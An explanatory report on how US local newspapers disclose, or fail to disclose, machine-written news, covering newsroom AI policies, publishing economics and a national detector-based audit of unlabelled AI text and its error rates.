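# Disclosure of machine-written news and its decline at local newspapers

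## What machine-written news is, and why local papers use it

Machine-written news is news text whose wording comes from software. The first programs turned company accounts and sports results into short reports. In the 2020s newsrooms added language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which can draft an article on almost any subject. Local newspapers in the United States have adopted these tools while losing staff, readers and advertising. Many newsrooms promise to tell readers when software wrote an article. Such a statement, called a disclosure, can appear on the article itself or in a policy on the newspaper's website, but much machine-written text reaches readers without one.

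One Sunday in July 2025, the Wisconsin State Journal, a daily newspaper in Madison, ran a front-page story about a development plan for the city's downtown. Readers had only the byline, which names the writer, to show them where the story came from. Later that day the paper replaced the story with a re-reported version. In a disclaimer, it explained that the original contained information and quotes from a fabricated source, the result of unauthorized AI use, as Shreiner recounts in *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* The paper then fired the reporter.

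The byline correctly named the person responsible for the story, but it didn't show how she had produced it. A story based on ten interviews would have had the same byline.

### Templates and language models

In the older kind of machine-written news, software fills in the blanks in a story template. In 2014 the Associated Press (AP), an agency whose stories newspapers across the country print, announced that software would eventually write most of its reports on the quarterly earnings of US companies. Colford describes the process in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*. Zacks Investment Research, a data firm, compiles the figures as companies release them. A program from a second firm, Automated Insights, uses them to produce a story of 150 to 300 words within seconds, following a structure that AP and Automated Insights worked out beforehand.

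A very simple template, invented here as an example, would be "[Company] earned [amount] last quarter, [up/down] from [amount] a year earlier." The program looks up the two amounts and compares them to pick the right word. Because people write every sentence pattern in advance, an error in a story nearly always comes from a wrong number in the data. White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* reported the following year that testing had turned up a fair number of errors, that AP and its suppliers had fixed the causes, and that the remaining mistakes almost always started with a mistyped figure. The system was by then producing more than 3,000 stories a quarter, against about 300 when the staff wrote them by hand. AP was describing its own product and gave no error counts, but its account of the errors is easy to believe given how templates work.

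AP labelled these stories too. Each one ended with links to an explanation of the automation, and AP encouraged the newspapers that used the stories to include the links, but each newspaper decided whether to do so. A supplier's disclosure can fail to reach readers in the same way with any syndicated content, meaning material that an outside supplier makes and many newspapers print.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, rather than using approved sentences as a template does. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of text. An editor can give it unstructured text that a template can't handle, such as a school board's minutes or a police press release, and get back a draft news story. But the draft can be wrong even when the source material is right. The model may add a quote that nobody gave or an official who does not exist, in prose as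 smooth as the rest. Such a fluent but false or unsupported statement is usually called a hallucination. An editor can check an AP earnings story by comparing a few numbers with the company's accounts, but has to check everything in a model's draft, including whether the people in it are real.

How much of the text a model wrote also matters. AI-generated text is written entirely or mostly by a language model. AI-assisted text is written partly by a person and partly by a model, or drafted by a model and then edited by a person. A high-school sports roundup published exactly as a model wrote it is AI-generated. A council story that a model drafted from a reporter's notes and the reporter then reworked is AI-assisted. The boundary is unclear because editing can mean anything from a glance to an hour's work, and readers see only the finished page.

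Some uses, such as transcribing an interview, don't show in an article's wording. Tomás Dodds, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Shreiner that even transcription matters, because the reporter gives the whole recording to the company that runs the software. The risk there is mainly to sources, and readers have more at stake when a model writes the sentences.

### What a byline, a label and a policy promise

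A newspaper that prints a byline promises that the named person wrote the article and is responsible for it. Readers know whom to complain to, and the reporter has a reputation to lose.

A label is a byline, note or icon that a newspaper puts on an article to disclose how it produced that article. "Produced automatically with data from Zacks" would be a useful label, because a reader who doubts a figure would know where to check it. A vague label such as "AI may have contributed to this story" would leave readers unsure what the software did and whether anyone checked the article.

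In a public AI policy, a newsroom says what it will and won't use AI for, and often promises to label the results. Readers can't learn from the policy alone how a particular article was produced. The policy can even mislead them if the newsroom doesn't keep its promise, because someone who has read it will reasonably assume that a person wrote any unlabelled article. That reader is then worse off than one who never saw the policy. Readers can rarely check whether the promise is kept, since usually only people inside the newsroom know how a story was produced.

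There are two main reasons to ask newspapers to disclose machine-written news. The first is that readers can then judge how far to rely on the text. Language models make particular kinds of mistakes, so a reader who knows that a model wrote a story can be warier of an unfamiliar name or a neat quotation. The second is that somebody should answer for errors. Edward Malthouse, a professor at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, told Shreiner that journalists who use these tools must do so. "You have to take responsibility for your content," he said.

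These reasons do not always call for the same notice. A byline that says only "AI" warns readers but leaves no one accountable for the article, while a reporter's byline on an AI-generated article identifies someone accountable but gives readers no warning. Even when a reporter is named, it may be unclear who is responsible. Lee Enterprises, the chain that owns the Wisconsin State Journal, had installed the AI software on the reporter's work computer. Dodds granted that a journalist should know the basics but pointed to an organization without clear guidelines or training.

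Newspapers can fairly leave their spelling checkers undisclosed, as they always have, but they have a much weaker case for not disclosing tools that can invent a source. An editor might argue that the tool is the paper's own business if the paper stands behind every word. With these tools, that requires a check that a hurried newsroom may skip, and readers cannot see whether anyone made it. Dodds thinks readers already assume journalists use AI, so newsrooms should "just tell them".

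### The business that is shrinking

Newsrooms are hurried because they have so few people left. Medill publishes a yearly count of local news outlets across the country. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the United States lost 170 newspapers, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). About 5,400 remain, down 40% from nearly 9,000 in 2004. Fischer's *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive* (2026) compares the 170 closures and mergers with 148 in the previous year's report, a rise of roughly 15%. Part of that rise may come from a longer counting period, since July 2025 to August 2026 can be as much as fourteen months.

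The closures leave some counties without any source of professional, locally based news. Medill's researchers call these counties news deserts in the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). There are now 238 of them, 26 more than a year earlier. Medill found 75 new outlets in the past year, but startups fill few of these gaps because most open in cities.

Newspaper jobs have disappeared faster than newspapers. In *The State of Local News 2025*, Metzger (2025) counted 91,550 people working in the newspaper industry in 2024, in all occupations from reporters to press operators. The industry had lost more than 270,000 jobs since 2005, over three-quarters of its workforce. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* uses a different, seasonally adjusted series, in which employment fell from 85,700 in December 2024 to 78,800 in December 2025. The two series can't be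 combined, but both show a decline. At the Southern Illinoisan, a regional paper in Marion, Illinois, three news reporters cover an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

Industry analysts cited by the Local News Initiative expect newspaper revenue to drop about 5% in 2026, and the price of newsprint rose nearly 18% over the past year. Papers increasingly rely on subscriptions, but fewer than one in five Americans pays for news. Online advertising depends on visits, which are also falling. Metzger found that monthly page views at the websites of 100 of the largest newspapers had declined by more than 45% on average in four years, and only 11 of the sites had grown. The decline coincided with the arrival of AI summaries in search engines, which give people the gist of a story without a visit to the newspaper's site. A year later, Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026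 State of Local News Report* (2026) put the drop in digital traffic to local newspapers at 50%.

When a large newspaper company buys an AI writing tool or drops an AI label, the change can reach readers in dozens of towns at once. By Metzger's count, the ten largest companies held nearly a quarter of all newspapers in 2025 and 60% of the dailies. Gannett, since renamed USA Today Co., had 297 papers and Lee Enterprises had 112. Fischer reports that the largest companies accounted for less than 10% of the past year's closures, while midsize private chains accounted for more than 40% and smaller independent owners for about a third. The largest companies are cutting staff instead, with severe layoffs in late summer 2026 at dailies owned by McClatchy, Lee and USA Today Co.

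A publisher in this position has a reasonable case for using AI. Before 2014 AP covered the earnings of about 300 companies a quarter, and automation brought many newspapers reports on local companies that AP had never sent them. White also reported that automation freed about a fifth of the time staff had spent on earnings stories. A paper with three reporters could use a model to write stories from the minutes of meetings that nobody on the staff could attend. Some towns would otherwise get no story about those meetings.

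The model saves only writing time, however. It cannot report that the council chamber was full of angry parents if the minutes leave them out. With or without AI, a publisher can put out a lot of news with little original reporting. Metzger found that Patch, a network of local news sites, had grown from just under 2,000 sites to more than 11,000 in a year, and that 535 of them offered original local reporting. Almost all the others were collections of news briefs in aggregated newsletters.

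### Why a cheap article pays

A simple calculation shows why publishing many stories appeals to newspapers. The numbers are invented, and only the relations between them matter. Suppose advertisers pay a newspaper $10 per thousand page views, or one cent a view. A reporter's story takes a day and costs $200. A model's story costs almost nothing to produce, but an editor paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes checking it, which adds $5. The reporter's story is much more popular.

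| | Cost | Page views | Advertising income | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's story | $200 | 5,000 | $50 | −$150 |
| Model's story, checked | $5 | 800 | $8 | +$3 |
| Model's story, unchecked | about $0 | 800 | $8 | +$8 |

An article pays for itself when its views, multiplied by the income per view, exceed its cost. The reporter's story needs 20,000 views to do this, and the checked AI story needs 500. The table leaves out subscriptions, which people are more likely to buy because of the reporter's story, so it makes reporting look like a worse investment than it is. For a paper that earns most of its income from page views, however, the table is roughly accurate.

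If traffic falls by half, as it has for local newspapers, a site that earned $5,000 a week from 100 stories by reporters will earn $2,500. To make up the difference at $3 apiece, it would need 834 checked AI stories a week. Checking them would take 139 hours, the work of about three and a half full-time editors. Without the check, it would need only 313 stories and no editors. In this example, paying someone to read an AI article before publication accounts for nearly all of its cost, so the check is the obvious expense to cut.

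The gain is also small. If 300 of the 800 people who open the checked story would otherwise have opened something else on the same site, the paper makes nothing from it.

A label could reduce the gain further. Edgerly and Franklin (2026), in *The Medill Survey 2026*, asked 1,223 adults in the Chicago area about AI in news and found them deeply skeptical of any use beyond help with spelling and grammar. People do not always click the way they answer surveys, but if a label put off one reader in four, the checked story would get 600 views and earn $6, and the gain would drop from $3 to $1.

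In this example, labelling costs the paper $2 an article, while leaving the label off costs money only if someone finds out. If a scandal over an unlabelled article would cost the paper $10,000, and a label would have prevented it, labelling is cheaper only if such scandals happen more than once in every 5,000 articles. A publisher who thinks nobody is checking will expect far fewer scandals than that.

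## What newsroom AI policies ask for

The Philadelphia Inquirer promises to be clear with readers when AI "plays a significant role in what they see". Its *AI Usage Policy*, updated on December 3, 2025, also covers tools that "meaningfully shape reporting or storytelling" and any other "substantial" use in creating a news product. The paper doesn't define "significant", "meaningfully" or "substantial", so its own editors have to decide whether a story partly written by a model needs a label.

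Many newsrooms promise to disclose AI use when the software did a lot of the work, but leave smaller uses unmentioned. Others require a notice for any AI-assisted article or ban AI writing altogether.

### Where different newsrooms draw the line

The Guardian's threshold for disclosure resembles the Inquirer's. The newspaper now uses a footnote to signal any significant use of generative AI, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*. Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance*, last amended in March 2026, applies to the company's journalists worldwide. An earlier version, quoted in MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code*, left less to judgment because it barred AI text from published journalism "outside of exceptional and specific circumstances" and required a notice on the article for every exception.

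Bloomberg News requires its journalists to clearly label AI that they use "in a significant way", according to Laura Zelenko, its head of editorial standards, in Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026). The newsroom also bars them from having AI write or edit a story from scratch.

Small newsrooms often start from a model text. The Poynter Institute, a nonprofit that trains journalists, offers one with a blank for the newsroom's name. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) sets the disclosure threshold at "a major role in a story or feature" and includes a promise to explain how and why the newsroom used AI. The *AI Policy* of FAVS News, a small newsroom, repeats that promise word for word but adds "organizing key points in stories", "tightening language" and fact-checking to the list of routine uses.

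The Recorder, a local paper in Massachusetts, discloses content "created primarily by AI" with a tagline or an editor's note. It exempts suggested headlines, story excerpts and basic editing of community press releases. A sister paper, the Amherst Bulletin, has the same policy text.

In Cleveland, the local chain Advance Local labels stories that a model drafts. Oremus and Nover (2026) describe a byline that pairs a reporter's name with "Advance Local Express Desk", and a note at the bottom saying that staff reviewed an article "produced with assistance from AI tools". Cleveland Scene reported an earlier, more exact note on the same website, which said that generative AI had produced "an initial draft".

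A few American newspapers have stricter rules. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) quotes one policy that requires journalists to disclose AI use and its limitations whenever editors approve AI-assisted content for publication. It also quotes the policy of the Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, which forbids generative AI in content production "in all circumstances".

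News agencies' rules affect a lot of syndicated content. When AP issued its first standards for generative AI in 2023, Barrett wrote in *Standards around generative AI* that the agency did not see AI as a replacement for journalists "in any way". By July 2026, AP allowed its journalists to use AI for early research, translation, transcription, document summaries, headlines and help with grammar if a journalist reviewed all the output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). Those rules may be out of date, since Patrick White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) lists an AP announcement of updated standards in October. The German agency dpa's guidelines, dated June 2026, forbid reporting generated solely by AI and require a final human review.

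A review rule governs how the newsroom works but by itself gives readers no information. A newspaper that prints an agency story has no label to pass on unless the agency wrote one.

### One story under several policies

Suppose a school board votes to close an elementary school. A reporter attends the meeting, takes two pages of notes and pastes them into a language model, which returns a 450-word article. She corrects one figure, changes a verb and cuts the last sentence. Her editor reads it in five minutes and publishes it under her byline. She did the reporting, but the model wrote nearly all of the text.

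| Policy | What triggers disclosure | Where the notice goes | The school board story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian, March 2026 | Significant use | Footnote | Label |
| The Inquirer, December 2025 | Significant, meaningful or substantial use | Not specified | Label, on a natural reading |
| Bloomberg News, as described in July 2026 | Significant use | Not specified | Not allowed |
| Poynter template, June 2025 | A major role in the story | Not specified | Depends on the meaning of "major" |
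| The Recorder | Content created primarily by AI, with exemptions | Tagline or editor's note | Label |
| Cleveland.com (Advance Local), early 2026 | A model drafted the story | Byline and note at the bottom | Label |
| Policy quoted by Russell and colleagues | Any approved AI-assisted content | Not specified | Label |
| The Michigan Daily | None, because AI content is banned | None | Not allowed |

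Most of these policies, read in good faith, call for a label, but an editor who would rather not print one could argue against it. An Inquirer editor could say that the tool only typed up the story, because a person did the reporting, chose what to write down and checked the result. At FAVS News, turning notes into an article looks a lot like "organizing key points in stories", which the policy lists among ordinary uses. FAVS News still promises to disclose a major role, but the list makes it easier to believe that the tool's role was minor.

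If the school district had sent a press release and the model had tidied it up, the Recorder could also have left off the label by treating the work as basic editing. Readers might want a label more in that case, since no reporter would have attended the meeting.

The bans give readers a simple promise, but they have a different weakness: a reporter who breaks one is unlikely to tell readers. A Bloomberg reporter who published the school board story would have broken a rule, and labelling the story would mean admitting it. The same is true at Axios, whose head of standards, Eileen O'Reilly, told Columbia Journalism Review that it creates no text with generative AI.

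Local television stations face a similar problem when they turn broadcast scripts into web articles. News 5 Cleveland announced in *News 5 makes change to AI policy* (2026) that some web stories would carry a notice that a journalist had reported the story on air and AI had helped convert it. This standard is easier to apply than "significant" because staff know whether the software converted a script.

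### Approval, freelancers and suppliers

The Guardian requires a senior editor's approval for significant AI use, according to Creative Brands' *The Guardian Updates Editorial Code to Define Clear Rules for Generative AI*. The code lists the posts that count as senior duty editor, including five for the United States. Reuters has an AI governance committee, chaired by its editor in chief, that meets monthly to test tools against the agency's standards and can shut one down. Such a committee approves tools, but whoever is editing an article that day still decides whether it needs a label.

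Poynter recommends that newsrooms form an AI committee with a designated leader and members from every department, including the business side. That is hard at a paper with three reporters, where the person who approves AI use may well be the same person who needs the story on deadline.

Freelancers can face stricter rules than staff. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the New York Times warned its freelancers not to use AI tools to draft, edit or rephrase their writing, while staff journalists had separate guidelines and approved tools. That same month, a correction had revealed an AI-fabricated quote in an article by the paper's own Canada bureau chief. The Guardian applies the same code to employees, casual workers, freelancers and outside contributors.

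The Inquirer expects other news organizations whose work it publishes to follow compatible AI principles, and says it periodically reviews their policies and practice. This is one of the few clauses in these policies that deal with suppliers. A periodic review will not catch an isolated bad article, and the Inquirer does not promise to label a supplier's AI text. Russell and colleagues suggest asking outside contributors, who know whether they used AI, for a signed statement about it with each submission.

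Newsrooms also depend on the companies that make their AI tools. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research review from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, describes a study of the terms of service for 16 of these tools. Most of the contracts let the developer change the terms without notice. Few newsroom policies specify when relying on an outside tool is appropriate.

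### What happens when someone breaks the rules

The Michigan Daily has the clearest penalty: a section editor or the editor in chief can fire a staff member for using generative AI to produce content. Bloomberg makes every journalist responsible for every word they publish and treats plagiarism as a firing offense. OPB, the public broadcaster in Oregon, tells its audience that journalists "remain responsible for every story we publish". The Inquirer accepts responsibility for everything it publishes but sets no penalty for a missing label.

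Anika Collier Navaroli, who directs Columbia Journalism School's center for journalism ethics and security, told Columbia Journalism Review that organizations often have internal rules that are more detailed than the policies on their websites. Readers can't tell whether such rules exist or what they require.

The reporter whom the Wisconsin State Journal fired said she had received no training and no written AI policy, according to Shreiner. An employer can punish a reporter for using AI even if it has told readers nothing about its own AI use.

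The Guardian's terms of employment require staff to follow its code, and readers can complain about breaches to the readers' editor and appeal to a review panel. At most other British newspapers, readers can complain to IPSO, an outside regulator. IPSO's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* invites complaints about articles that may breach the regulator's code, including those in which people suspect AI content. But readers have to suspect a problem before they can complain, and a well-written AI article with no label gives them little reason to suspect one.

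The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) has a professional code for American newspapers. Its ethics committee met in Indianapolis in June 2026 to redraft the code for the first time in 12 years, mainly because of AI (Noveck, 2026, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*). The 967-word draft is voluntary, like its predecessors, and SPJ cannot enforce it.

A publisher can also change its own policy. In a draft union contract at one Gannett paper, the company reserved the right to modify its AI rules "from time to time", according to Digiday.

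### How many newsrooms have a policy, and whether journalists follow it

These examples come from organizations with written policies, but many organizations have none. Of 200 American newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked, 186 had no public AI policy. In late 2024 the Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed 221 journalists in the Global South, and about 80% said their newsrooms had none. CNTI, which reports the survey, thinks the figure has almost certainly changed since. The figure also can't be applied to American local papers.

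CNTI also reviewed three peer-reviewed papers that together cover 97 policies from the European Union, Latin America and 22 individual countries. The newsrooms share the priorities of openness about AI use, human supervision of the tools and human checking of the results. Few policies explain how to carry these out or who is responsible for enforcing them. Some allow "proper" or "appropriate" uses without defining either word. Older rules on photo editing had the same problem, since journalists and editors could disagree about what counted as "excessive" retouching.

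Copying another newsroom's policy makes this worse. Tomás Dodds, the Wisconsin professor who helps newsrooms write AI policies, warned in Shreiner's account that small newsrooms risk imitating large papers with different audiences and business models, which leaves their reporters with generic rules. Many newsrooms promise to keep a human involved, but Dodds asks when that person steps in and how much oversight they provide, which would be five minutes for the school board story.

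There is much less evidence on whether journalists follow these policies. CNTI is fairly hopeful, because research on social media rules found that journalists generally followed them even when the rules restricted what they could post. The comparison is limited because editors can see reporters' public posts, but a reporter who pastes her notes into a chatbot on her own phone leaves no public trace. Claudia Báez, a member of CNTI's working group, says that journalists in Latin American newsrooms often use personal AI tools without oversight, even where a formal policy exists. She points to El Espectador, a Colombian newspaper where AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months.

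Some editors trust training more than written policies. Reuters requires all its journalists to take an updated AI course every year, and the Guardian has made training mandatory. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, said of its policy, "I doubt anyone ever looks at it." He relies instead on the newsroom's ethics and culture. That may work in a company whose staff talk to each other every day, but readers have no way to inspect that culture.

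### The argument over "substantial" use

The main argument for a threshold is that labeling every article would not inform readers. Nearly every article now passes through a spelling checker, and many begin with an automatic transcript. If all of them carried an AI notice, readers would soon ignore it.

Navaroli, by contrast, calls for a more radical transparency in Columbia Journalism Review's *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?* and tries it on her own column. She discloses that she asked ChatGPT for synonyms, that she pays attention to most of the squiggly lines under her spelling, and that autocomplete reminded her how to spell "chagrin". She also says she asked Google's AI about something she half remembered. It agreed with her but could not produce a source, and she cut the claim from her draft.

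Her account is more informative than any standard label, but it takes several paragraphs. That length suits a column about AI. A similar account under a 300-word story on a road closure could be longer than the story.

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a week. Its staff use some kind of AI tool on 95 of them, and a model drafted nine of those 95. A reader who picks an article at random has a 9% chance of getting one drafted by a model. If the newspaper labels every use of AI, the chance for a labelled article is 9 in 95, or about 9.5%, so the reader learns almost nothing from the label about whether a model drafted the article.

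Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles, nine of them drafted by a model. If it labels only substantial AI use and applies that standard honestly, it labels all nine and no others. This is the best case for a threshold. But if the editors decide that eight of the nine drafts had enough human editing to escape the label, the newspaper prints one label, and 8 of the 99 unlabelled articles, about 8%, are still model drafts, though a reader who trusts the policy would think none are.

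An editor who has spent an hour fixing a model's draft may sincerely feel that it has become her own work. But the publisher saves money by using the model and may lose readers by disclosing it, so doubtful cases will tend to go unlabelled. The publisher also decides what "substantial" means, and nobody outside the newsroom sees the cases it chose not to label.

A disclosure threshold would be harder to get around if it described an event, such as "a model wrote the first draft." That remains true of the school board story however long the reporter spends editing. "Created primarily by AI" is looser, because enough rewriting could bring the model's share of the words below half even if the opening, order and emphasis came from the model. Russell and colleagues recommend that newsrooms publish lists of specific uses that need no disclosure, need disclosure or are forbidden. They suggest listing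 grammar checks as needing no disclosure, summaries and deeper rewrites as needing it, and full article generation as forbidden.

Readers may also respond better to specific wording. Cynthia Tu of Sahan Journal, a nonprofit newsroom in Minnesota, told Columbia Journalism Review that Sahan's readers tend to react worse when the newsroom mentions AI without explaining how and why it used the technology. Poynter advises newsrooms to explain exactly how they used AI and how a person checked the result.

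Even a precise rule depends on someone recording how AI was used. Russell and colleagues suggest that reporters keep notes or logs of their AI use as they write. An editor could then check whether the school board story began as a model's draft, but readers could do so only if the newspaper published the log.

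## A national audit of undisclosed AI text in 1,528 newspapers

Newspapers do not normally publish logs of their AI use, so outsiders have to judge from an article's text whether a language model wrote it. An AI detector is a program that makes this estimate. Russell and colleagues ran one on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It flagged 17,059, or 9.1%, as AI-written in whole or in part. The researchers then examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure of AI use in only seven.

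### How the audit worked

Developers train a detector on texts written by people and by models until it can tell the two apart by their wording. Unlike watermarking, this method does not require the AI company to have marked the text in advance.

The researchers used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits an article into segments, estimates how likely it is that AI wrote each one, and combines the estimates into a label for the whole article. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. The mixed group includes articles in which some passages look human and others look machine-written. Russell and colleagues also included articles that Pangram rated only "possibly" or "likely" AI, so the mixed label sometimes reflects uncertainty about the whole article.

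A mixed label doesn't show what the AI did. A reporter who had a model write her last three paragraphs could get the same label as one who had it polish three paragraphs she wrote herself.

The researchers started with a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those with a working RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a site's latest articles. About twice a week, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each feed. For some large papers, including the Washington Post, they used a database instead. Three-quarters of the listed sites dropped out, and print-only papers were never on the list. The 9.1% therefore describes newspapers with working feeds, and the rate at other papers could be higher or lower.

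### Large papers and small papers

Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, more than five times the share. The gap is much smaller when every newspaper counts equally, regardless of how many articles it published. By that measure, the average smaller paper had 8.5% of its articles flagged, compared with 5.0% for the average larger paper.

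Even those averages overstate the difference between typical papers, because a few small papers with very high shares of flagged articles raise the average for their group. At least one had every article flagged. The median small paper had 2.9% of its articles flagged, and the median large paper had 1.8%.

Russell and colleagues ran two statistical tests comparing newspaper-level AI use at only 24 large papers with that at 750 small ones. The first test compared averages and found a difference that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time (p = 0.032). The second compared the papers' rankings, which a few extreme papers can't distort much, and found no significant difference (p = 0.634). The researchers call this modest evidence that smaller papers use more AI on average, which seems right.

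The article-level gap is wider partly because a few big national papers published so many articles. The New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published roughly 10,000 in total, and Pangram flagged only 0.7% of their news articles. The circulation figures are also weak because they cover about half of the newspapers, date mainly from 2019 and count only printed copies.

Most small papers had few flagged articles, but a minority had a great many, so a reader can't infer much about a small paper's use of AI from its size.

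### Owners, topics and languages

Ownership is a better indicator of where the flagged articles are. The newspaper chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media had rates above 15%, while Hearst and Nash Holdings, which owns the Washington Post, were below 1%. Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* gives rates of 20.9% for Boone and 13.4% for Advance Publications, the parent of the chain that labels AI drafts in Cleveland. Those figures come from the first version of the audit, released in October 2025.

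The chains differ in what they use AI for. Pangram flagged 81% of Advance's weather stories. At Boone, it flagged 67.7% of science and technology stories and 55.7% of lifestyle stories. At CherryRoad, it flagged 37.8% of sports stories. For Lee Enterprises, which owns the Wisconsin State Journal, the researchers single out foreign policy stories, of which Pangram flagged 15.4%.

These narrower figures are less reliable than the national rate because some may be based on as few as five articles. They also changed between versions of the audit. *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated* (Tobitt, 2025) reported the original figures as 74.4% for Advance's weather stories and 32.9% for Boone's lifestyle stories.

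Rates also varied by state, from 2.9% in New Hampshire to 16.5% in Maryland. Some of that variation may reflect which chains own the papers in each state.

Weather stories had the highest rate of AI text nationally at 27.7%, followed by science and technology at 16.1% and health at 11.7%. Crime and religion were both near 5%. Weather stories made up less than 1% of the sample, however, and accounted for about 390 of the 17,059 flagged articles. Without them, the national rate would still be 9.0%.

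Pangram flagged 8.0% of articles in English and 31.0% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. The gap may exist because Pangram mistook machine translations of human-written articles for AI writing. To test this, Russell and colleagues had a language model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. On average, 83% of the translations got the same verdict as the English original. When the verdict changed, Pangram had usually flagged the original but not the translation. This happened with 32 of the 300 Spanish translations, while the reverse happened with four.

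Translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the researchers tried only one translation model. Pangram is also weaker outside English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a later version, Pangram 4, caught about 71% of the AI-written texts in a non-English test set. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's intended use. The 31% is best treated as a rough figure.

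### Opinion pages, advice columns and invented reporters

At the three national papers, AI text turned up mostly in opinion pieces. Between June and September 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of them, more than six times the rate for the papers' news articles.

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Wall Street Journal | 5.0% | 0.7% |
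| New York Times | 2.9% | 1.8% |

Guest writers such as politicians, executives and scientists wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, while experienced columnists had rates of AI use below 0.5%. About 86% of the flagged pieces mixed human and AI text. An editor who receives a finished essay from a senator's office may not know how it was written, so a newspaper's rules for its own staff won't cover this text.

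The researchers found AI-written replies in "Dear Annie", a syndicated advice column, but could not measure how common they were because the column is scattered across many newspapers' websites. People who write to an advice columnist expect a particular person to consider their problem, so they have more reason to feel cheated by AI text than readers of a weather forecast do.

A quotation can also come from a model without the reporter knowing, so even a newsroom that follows a strict AI policy could print one. Pangram labelled an article about a grant for school grounds in the Calexico Chronicle, a California paper, as human-written but flagged a long quote in it as AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think someone probably gave the reporter the quote ready-made. They found flagged quotes in about 970 articles that Pangram otherwise labelled human-written.

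The Argonaut was the most extreme case. Everything the researchers examined in it was AI-generated and published under the bylines of invented AI reporters. The researchers could find no information about any of the newspaper's staff.

The audit also followed ten reporters, nearly all with at least ten years' experience, who each had three or more flagged articles in the main sample. The researchers collected 20,132 of their articles, going back to before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Pangram flagged almost none of the early articles, but the flagged share rose to 15.7% in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. For the heaviest user, it flagged 519 of 576 articles in 2025. None of the ten disclosed any AI use to readers. The researchers emailed those with public addresses, and none replied. Because the researchers picked these reporters for having flagged articles, the 40% can't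 be generalized to other reporters.

### Few disclosures, and many errors

The audit found seven disclosures in 200 articles, or 3.5%. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 1.7% and 7.0%. The first version of the audit checked only 100 articles and found five disclosures, or 5%, which is within that range. The older result still appears in the abstract that Russell and colleagues published in the proceedings of a July 2026 conference.

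If 3.5% held for all 17,059 flagged articles, about 600 would have carried a disclosure and nearly 16,500 would not. But the sample took one article per newspaper, so a chain that labels many similar stories counts for little in it. Advance, for example, labels many weather stories. Tobitt quotes a note on one at PennLive, an Advance site in Pennsylvania, saying that generative AI produced "an initial draft" and staff edited it. Weather stories are only about 2% of flagged articles, though, so the overall disclosure rate would stay in single digits even if all of them were labeled.

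Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy, so most broke no published rule by leaving AI text unlabeled. Another 12 had policies that allowed AI, and two banned AI content. If an article at a paper with a ban was flagged, a reporter may have broken the rule, but the detector may also have been wrong, or a source may have used AI to write a quote.

Some of the flagged articles may not have needed a label even under a good policy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram on summaries of scientific papers from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64% of them after a language model lightly edited them. Many newsroom policies would treat such editing as routine. The check therefore shows how rarely newspapers disclose AI use of any kind, but not how many of these articles used AI in ways the Inquirer or the Guardian would call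 significant.

The case for disclosure is stronger for fully AI-generated articles because so many of them contained mistakes. The researchers fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucination in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and at least one factual error of the same kind in five of those labelled human-written.

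Some of the errors were serious. An article in the LA Sentinel said that 52% of adult women in the country were on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, when the correct figure was 19%. In the Suncoast News, most of the quotes from a county board meeting did not match the transcript. The Advocate-Messenger, a Kentucky paper, said in an article on its own history that it printed five days a week, when it printed two.

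With 100 articles in each group, the error rates are uncertain, roughly 32% to 51% for AI-generated articles and 2% to 11% for human-written ones, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The software may not have caused all the extra errors. Newspapers that publish unedited AI text may have fewer editors to catch anyone's mistakes, and the two groups may have covered different subjects.

Human-written articles still account for more of the errors in newspapers than AI-generated ones, because there are so many more of them. Applied to the whole sample, error rates of 41% for AI-generated articles and 5% for human-written ones give about 4,000 and 8,500 articles with errors. A label would tell readers which articles are eight times as likely to contain errors.

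### How many of the flags could be wrong

All these figures depend on the detector Pangram. Russell and colleagues estimated its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags as AI, from 5,029 opinion pieces that the three national papers published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with a language model. Pangram flagged five of them, or 0.10%.

At that rate, 186,507 human-written articles would produce about 187 false flags. Pangram flagged 17,059. The table repeats the calculation with other rates.

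| False positive rate | Basis | Expected false flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
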